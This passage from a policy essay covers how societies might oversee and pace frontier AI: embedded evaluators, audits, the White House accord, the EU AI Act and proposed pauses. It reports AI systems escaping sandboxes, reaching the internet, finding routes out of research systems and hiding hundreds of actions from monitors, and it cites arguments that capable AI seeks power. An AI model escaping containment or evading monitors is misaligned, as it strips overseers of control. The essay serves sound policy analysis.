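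Access also achieves little if evaluators can't analyse what they find. METR staff and another researcher spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With a larger team or more time, the investigators would have relied less on agents, and the four-month and six-week assessments are at least an improvement on six days.

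UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits what METR can see but not what it can do, because a bank inspector works for an agency that can issue orders, while METR can only publish. Supervision can fail even when the agency has that power. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the authority to act, but they moved too slowly.

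### Auditors, courts and the White House accord

An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard, while an evaluator may look for dangers that no standard mentions. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It does not require outside audits. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law classes as large, since these all earn more than $500 million. Illinois legislators proposed a stricter rule in 2025 that would require an outside auditor to check every year whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol. A developer could still pass this audit by following a weak protocol.

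Who pays an auditor can determine how honest the audit is. In an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors chosen and paid by the factories regularly reported illegal pollution as legal. The researchers assigned auditors to a random half of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report pollution as legal, and the factories they audited polluted less.

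The AI companies mostly use the older arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay for an evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own money, which would solve this problem, but it is unclear whether enough donors exist.

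The federal government has left audits to the AI companies. On September 29th 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised internal controls during training and use, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to review the audits and make sure the company corrects any failings. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so the committee, which is part of the company's own board, is the only body in the accord with the power to stop a model.

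The accord's dates came later. After a meeting on December 3rd, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31st 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies will aim to have the directors' committees meet by that January date too. Auditing may therefore start a month before there are minimum standards to check against. Still, the accord has had some effect. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that its new assessments support its commitments under the accord.

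In October President Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). They have the authority to get a great deal done, but they are not AI specialists. The Force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report is due in early February 2027.

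Courts and consumer regulators can compel companies to cooperate, though usually only after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has opened an investigation, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to force executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. On November 16th, four months after the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The state's attorney general counts 80 incidents of "loss of control". If California wins, other developers will have a strong reason to be careful, but the models in dispute will probably be long out of date by then.

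### A regulator with power and too little expertise

On paper, the European Commission has the strongest combination of powers to inspect AI models and to act on what it finds. Under the AI Act it can demand a general-purpose model's documentation, evaluate the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that it can use these powers well. The Act leaves much of the detail to standards and codes that the industry helps to write. It divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, so it may be unclear who should act against an agent that works across several countries. Effective supervision also requires technical experts, who are expensive and hard for governments to hire.

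Gardhouse and colleagues also object that the Act treats an AI system as a finished product with stable risks. Their example is an agent running on Claude that managed a vending machine in Anthropic's office. It lost money, and an improved version did much better. But when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator who had inspected it only at Anthropic would have had good reason to approve it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional inspections don't equip regulators to oversee agents.

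The most serious objection to all these public bodies is that expertise is concentrated in companies. Britain's institute shows that a state can hire good researchers, and a regulator needs only enough of them to ask the right questions and recognise an evasive answer, not enough to build the model. However, METR's specialists have exceptional access and still failed to foresee how much AI was speeding up AI research. In-house expertise makes a public body less likely to be misled by a company, but it doesn't help with questions that no expert can yet answer.

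### AI inside government

Governments could also use AI to keep up. Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought argued in 2025 that the American government was adopting AI too slowly. In her view, agencies that don't use it will be unable to oversee companies that do, and may then install it during a crisis, without time to do so safely. She recommends easier purchasing, more technical staff and preparation for a fast expansion later. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, an agency that takes two years to approve a model will give its staff one whose time horizon is one sixty-fourth of the frontier's.

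Evidence of benefits from early trials is mixed. In late 2024 about 20,000 British officials tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the department for business found that users saved time on some tasks, but found no robust evidence that this made them more productive. Neither trial measured whether officials made better decisions. A test of Consult, a government tool, came closer to measuring this. The tool sorted more than 2,000 public comments on cosmetic procedures for the Scottish government and found nearly the same themes as officials did.

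Faster administration without good checks can be worse than slow administration. From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. If a man was unemployed for six months and earned A$26,000 in the other six, the program would assume he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and demand back benefits he had rightly claimed while unemployed. It raised false debts against more than 400,000 people before the government conceded in court in 2019 that the method was unlawful. The program used only simple arithmetic, so a ministry can make errors faster than the courts can correct them even without AI.

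Governments that use AI also risk becoming dependent on its suppliers. The American order against Claude Fable 5 kept the model out of use for nineteen days. If the tax authority had relied on it to answer letters, the order would have stopped part of the government's own work, and officials might have hesitated to issue it. A supplier could exploit such dependence without making any threat. An agency can protect itself by rehearsing a switch to another company's model, keeping staff who can do the work by hand, and running some models on its own computers. These precautions cost money, so they are easy to neglect until an agency needs them. Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes, and changing suppliers does little to prevent those.

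### Law that runs at machine speed

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes checking an agent's actions against the law while it acts. An independent registry would link every agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Each agent would also carry a machine-readable legal document stating what it may do, and software would check each action against this document and current law. For example, a company might register a purchasing agent under a director's name and require the director's approval for any order over £10,000. If the agent misbehaved, someone could revoke its authority, and businesses that deal only with registered agents would then refuse its orders.

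The proposal addresses a weakness of courts, which can take years to establish who was responsible for something an agent did in a second. It also has people make the important judgements before the agent acts, as a citizens' assembly would if it set a limit on acceptable risk. The agent's speed then matters much less, provided their rule fits the case.

Many legal rules do not translate well into code. A spending limit is easy to code, but a law may require "reasonable care", which a program would have to interpret. If a language model does the interpreting, the check depends on the same kind of system it is meant to control. Even a program that is right 99.9% of the time will make a thousand mistakes a day if it reviews a million actions daily, so people will still need a way to appeal. *Law at the Speed of AI* acknowledges that agents outside the registry are a limit of its design, and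 lists a formal analysis of possible attacks and real-world testing among its future work. A criminal would have no reason to register an agent, although an unregistered agent would be less useful if banks and shops refused to deal with it.

### National bodies and a worldwide technology

Each of these public bodies belongs to a single country or, in the EU's case, a bloc, while people use AI models all over the world. Governments have begun to share what they learn. Nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI institutes in November 2024, but the network can't give orders to developers. The AI Act reaches further because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it covers any company that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers that have to comply may find it cheaper to use the same safeguards everywhere.

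A single national authority can make an AI company change its service, as Italy's data protection regulator did in 2023. At the end of March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after telling users more about how it used their data and giving them more control over it. The regulator acted quickly, and it got most of what it wanted because it controlled access to a market that OpenAI valued. It had no authority over the models that OpenAI was training in the United States.

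## Slowing AI development so that human decisions can keep up

If new AI models arrived more slowly, regulators and assemblies would have more time for each decision, even if they couldn't work any faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrated the mismatch in speed between AI development and these institutions with Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

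Proposals to slow or halt AI development differ mainly in what makes developers stop and what lets them resume. Under a threshold policy, a developer pauses when a model becomes dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. Pacing would slow overall progress without stopping it. A prohibition would bar everyone from building superintelligence until certain conditions are met. The longest proposed halt would last until people with enhanced minds could take over the safety research.

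### Pauses triggered by a threshold

Several AI developers have promised not to exceed certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels and committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

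On paper, these policies come close to the margin reading, because they let a company continue only as far as it can handle at the time. They also impose little burden until a model is dangerous. But the developer sets the threshold, tests the model and judges the safeguards, and it can change the policy when stopping would be expensive.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge in its policy to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *What's Happening Now* (2026) describes the new policy as a commitment to be transparent and match rivals' safety efforts, which constrains Anthropic much less. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

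These exceptions exist because a company that stops alone may only hand its lead to a less careful competitor. But the exceptions remove much of the protection. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If so, few companies will ever have a lead they consider significant, so the condition for pausing will seldom be met.

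### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their most important work later that year:

| Company and month | What stopped | How long | What the company did meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until August 28th | Moved resources to safety |
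| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Had AI agents attack its research systems and repaired the flaws they found |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Moved staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security problems |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's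 own settings, which let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1st. It argued that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI itself judged whether the repairs were good enough. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

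Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. CEO Amodei says no incident prompted the delay and the company will extend it if security and safety are still unsatisfactory in January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

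Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped selling new models for long. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Only after those releases did Anthropic pause the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that the release was almost lost among the other news.

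The pauses show that a large developer can interrupt its main work and use the time productively, but they were short. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, a six-week delay makes that length about a fifth shorter on any later date than it would have been, and growth then continues at the same rate.

### Slowing the pace

A lasting slowdown achieves more than a single pause because it changes the growth rate. In the earlier example, supervision doubles every year and AI's task length doubles every four months, so a tenfold lead lasts 1.7 years. A six-week pause extends the lead by nine weeks if supervision keeps improving during the pause. If AI's task length doubled every eight months instead, the lead would last 6.6 years.

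In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested that developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer agreed to the pause.

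In 2026, AI companies and their employees revived the idea. Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (quoted in Manton, 2026, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*). More than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies then signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. They want the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they are not asking for a slowdown itself.

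In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that they have time to make the models safe and outside evaluators have time to confirm that the models are safe. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

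Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

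Critics doubt the first reason. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Giansiracusa, who sees no real cause for concern and thinks that AI's growing share of the code shows only that the technology is helpful. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on benchmarks give a time horizon 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures in its own research. That would be a good reason to distrust the most alarming dates. However, a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so the time horizon on real work would reach the benchmark estimate about 20 months later if it doubles every four months, or about three years later at the older pace of seven months. Naam says the gap has been widening, and the delay would be longer if that continues.

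### Waiting periods and limits relative to people

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes pacing as safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait and exempts safety work.

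A simple calculation shows what such a wait could achieve. Suppose each new model doubles the length of task that AI can do, and a developer needs 120 days to build it with the help of the previous one. If the developer made no progress on the next model while it waited, the growth rates would be:

| Waiting period | Time per generation | Growth in task length per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 120 days | 8.2-fold |
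| 14 days | 134 days | 6.6-fold |
| 60 days | 180 days | 4.1-fold |
| 90 days | 210 days | 3.3-fold |

The real effect would be smaller, because researchers and older models would keep working during the wait. Even a 90-day delay would not slow capability growth to the pace of supervision that doubles once a year. The exemption for safety work may matter more than the delay, since safety researchers would get each new model before capability researchers. The exemption could also be a loophole, because the same research can often serve both purposes. For example, a better way to make models follow instructions makes them both safer and more useful for building their successors.

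The entrepreneur Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), proposes a different rule, under which everyone except the company with the best model could use that model for frontier research. Howard argues that the frontier would then stand still by definition, and that no one company would gain too much power. The claim about power is more convincing than the claim about the frontier, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one, and the rule would stop that rival only after the frontier had moved.

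On November 30th, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which sounds much like the lead requirement. It proposes capping how far superintelligence may surpass people, arguing that people might be unable to control a system they can't begin to understand, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. But OpenAI assumes that AI will be smarter than people and seeks only to limit by how much, so it gives up the ability reading and defends a version of the margin reading. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

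The most important detail is how to measure the distance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Better predictors score lower. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores on OpenAI's own program code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open mathematical problems. If the scores use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until people can better monitor AI behaviour.

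A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computers. But Pachocki acknowledges that models become more capable when they reason at length before answering, without any change in perplexity. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build more dangerous systems. Perplexity also doesn't measure human ability, so someone would have to decide separately what limit would let people keep up.

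### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Hinton, Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first signatories, and more than 100,000 people have signed since.

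Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. Casar says Congress must ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". That phrase reasonably summarizes what the margin reading requires, but it is a poor legal test because a developer may not discover that a system is uncontrollable until after building it. A workable ban would have to apply earlier, to something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in training.

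The Statement's conditions raise a similar difficulty. The Statement doesn't say what share of scientists makes a consensus, or who counts as a scientist. A consensus could also be wrong, since experts who rely on the same evidence can all make the same mistake. However, a ban suits slow institutions better than any waiting period because it has no deadline. A citizens' assembly or a parliament could take years to decide, provided everyone obeyed the ban in the meantime.

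### A halt until people are enhanced

OpenAI would let its limits rise as human abilities grow, whereas the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have everyone wait for that growth before continuing. According to a January 2024 MIRI strategy document quoted by Carlsmith, they believe that humanity should not attempt to align advanced AI "at its current level of cognitive ability". In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest a very low threshold for international monitoring of computing power, perhaps as few as eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

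No route to enhancement is quick. Parents could choose among embryos by their genes, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this would gain only about 2.5 IQ points with the methods of the time. The children would also need some twenty years to grow up, and more to train as researchers. Brain implants already let some paralysed people control a computer, but nobody has shown that they make healthy people reason better. Carlsmith doubts that direct control of devices would help much, since controlling devices is not the main limit on human thought.

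A whole brain emulation would be a copy of a brain running on a computer. In 2024 scientists published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working copy. AI could speed up this research, but developers would first have to show that such an AI is safe to use. Without AI, the halt would probably have to last for decades.

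Carlsmith's main objection concerns safety. The standard argument that a capable AI would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, applies about as strongly to an agent with human motives. He adds that people may be fairly nice by default but are not especially willing to let others switch them off or change them. An emulation might be inaccurate, or its motives might drift, and it could be easier to give an AI the right motives.

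Enhancement is the only one of these proposals that raises human ability, but it might do so for very few people. Everyone else would then face the same kind of oversight problem with those few. It would be safer to enhance many people moderately, or to let elected bodies make the decisions about AI, with the enhanced researchers only advising them. Either would probably make the halt even longer.

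### Rivals who do not stop

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals won't. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18th, according to Freedom Bunker, while OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing restraint. A company with a three-month lead loses half of it by pausing for six weeks. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would limit how long the American companies could pause together.

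The American and Chinese governments have shown little interest in a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. That charge has some basis, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while asking it to cooperate, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such controls protect the American lead and so make a slowdown less risky for the United States, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. The two countries have at least agreed on a hotline for AI incidents.

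Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this is an objection to a unilateral pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would, the dispute is about diplomacy and verification. Otherwise, it is about whether developers can build advanced AI safely and how much the world would lose by waiting.

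Amodei also expects good examples to spread. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this pattern. Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence of this kind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that a company can set an example from second place, and that by racing to lead, Anthropic makes others race.

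### Checking who has slowed down

Nobody will slow down for long unless they can check that others are doing the same. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity, and OpenAI argued in 2023 that tracking both could help a great deal. But a fixed limit on computing power would become less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. After two years at that rate, developers could stay under the limit and still reach a level of performance that once took eight times as much computing power.

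Checking compliance with a waiting period is even harder. An inspector would have to establish that nobody in the company had used the new model for forbidden research, which means reading the model's usage records and distinguishing safety work from other work. Amodei relies on embedded evaluators for this. Mowshowitz worries that reluctant companies could write risk reports just to satisfy a law. He says that Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for California's law alongside its own policy. AI may eventually help with verification, for example by inspecting secret records or monitoring chips. But Carlsmith notes that if political will is the main obstacle to a pause, better technology may do little to bring one about.

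Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei's law would give a regulator great power with no explanation of what would keep the regulator honest. He also thinks established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Manton thinks a leading company could also benefit by continuing to earn billions of dollars while its competitors paused. These suspicions are good reasons to let people with nothing to gain set the terms of a slowdown, but they don't show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

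### The cost of waiting

A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a sixth of these deaths, 10 million more people would die because of a year's delay. Even counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

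This calculation favours slowing down for anyone who takes such a catastrophe seriously and thinks an extra year would make it less likely, but not for someone who considers the danger negligible or expects the year to achieve nothing. Disagreement about whether slowing down is worth the cost therefore comes mostly from disagreement about how dangerous AI is and what people would do with more time.

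### When to use a limited amount of restraint

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the dangers that matter now. He writes that studying them to prevent deception would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

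Carlsmith makes a related argument for saving restraint for the "sweet spot" when AI can already transform safety research but can't yet disempower humanity. Suppose developers can pause for only six months. If they pause before AI is much help, they gain six months of safety research. If they wait until AI makes safety researchers five times as productive, they gain 30 months' worth. Waiting would be better on average even if it cut the chance of a pause from 90% to 20%, since 20% of 30 months is more than 90% of six.

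This calculation leaves out the danger of waiting too long, since a developer that overshoots the sweet spot loses far more than a few months of research. It also assumes that the total amount of possible restraint is fixed, although, as Carlsmith acknowledges, early pauses may make later ones easier. The best time to pause may also depend on how the AI will be used. If AI becomes good at negotiation before it becomes good at safety research, a pause to reach international agreements should come first.

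The leading models of late 2026 are probably not yet at the ideal capability level for safety research. OpenAI's September tests showed that they are good at finding security flaws, but they are still poor at designing evaluations. This is a reason to use the current pauses for security work and save some restraint for later, if that is possible.

Legislatures need more time than engineers do. OpenAI found and repaired serious flaws in 11 days. Anthropic's delay is due to end in January 2027, the month the new Congress first meets, so that Congress would have little time to act before the delay ends. Amodei counts public deliberation among the benefits of a slower pace, but extra time doesn't guarantee it. The European Union has postponed its rules on human oversight by at least 16 months, and overseers will be better prepared by then only if someone trains and tests them.
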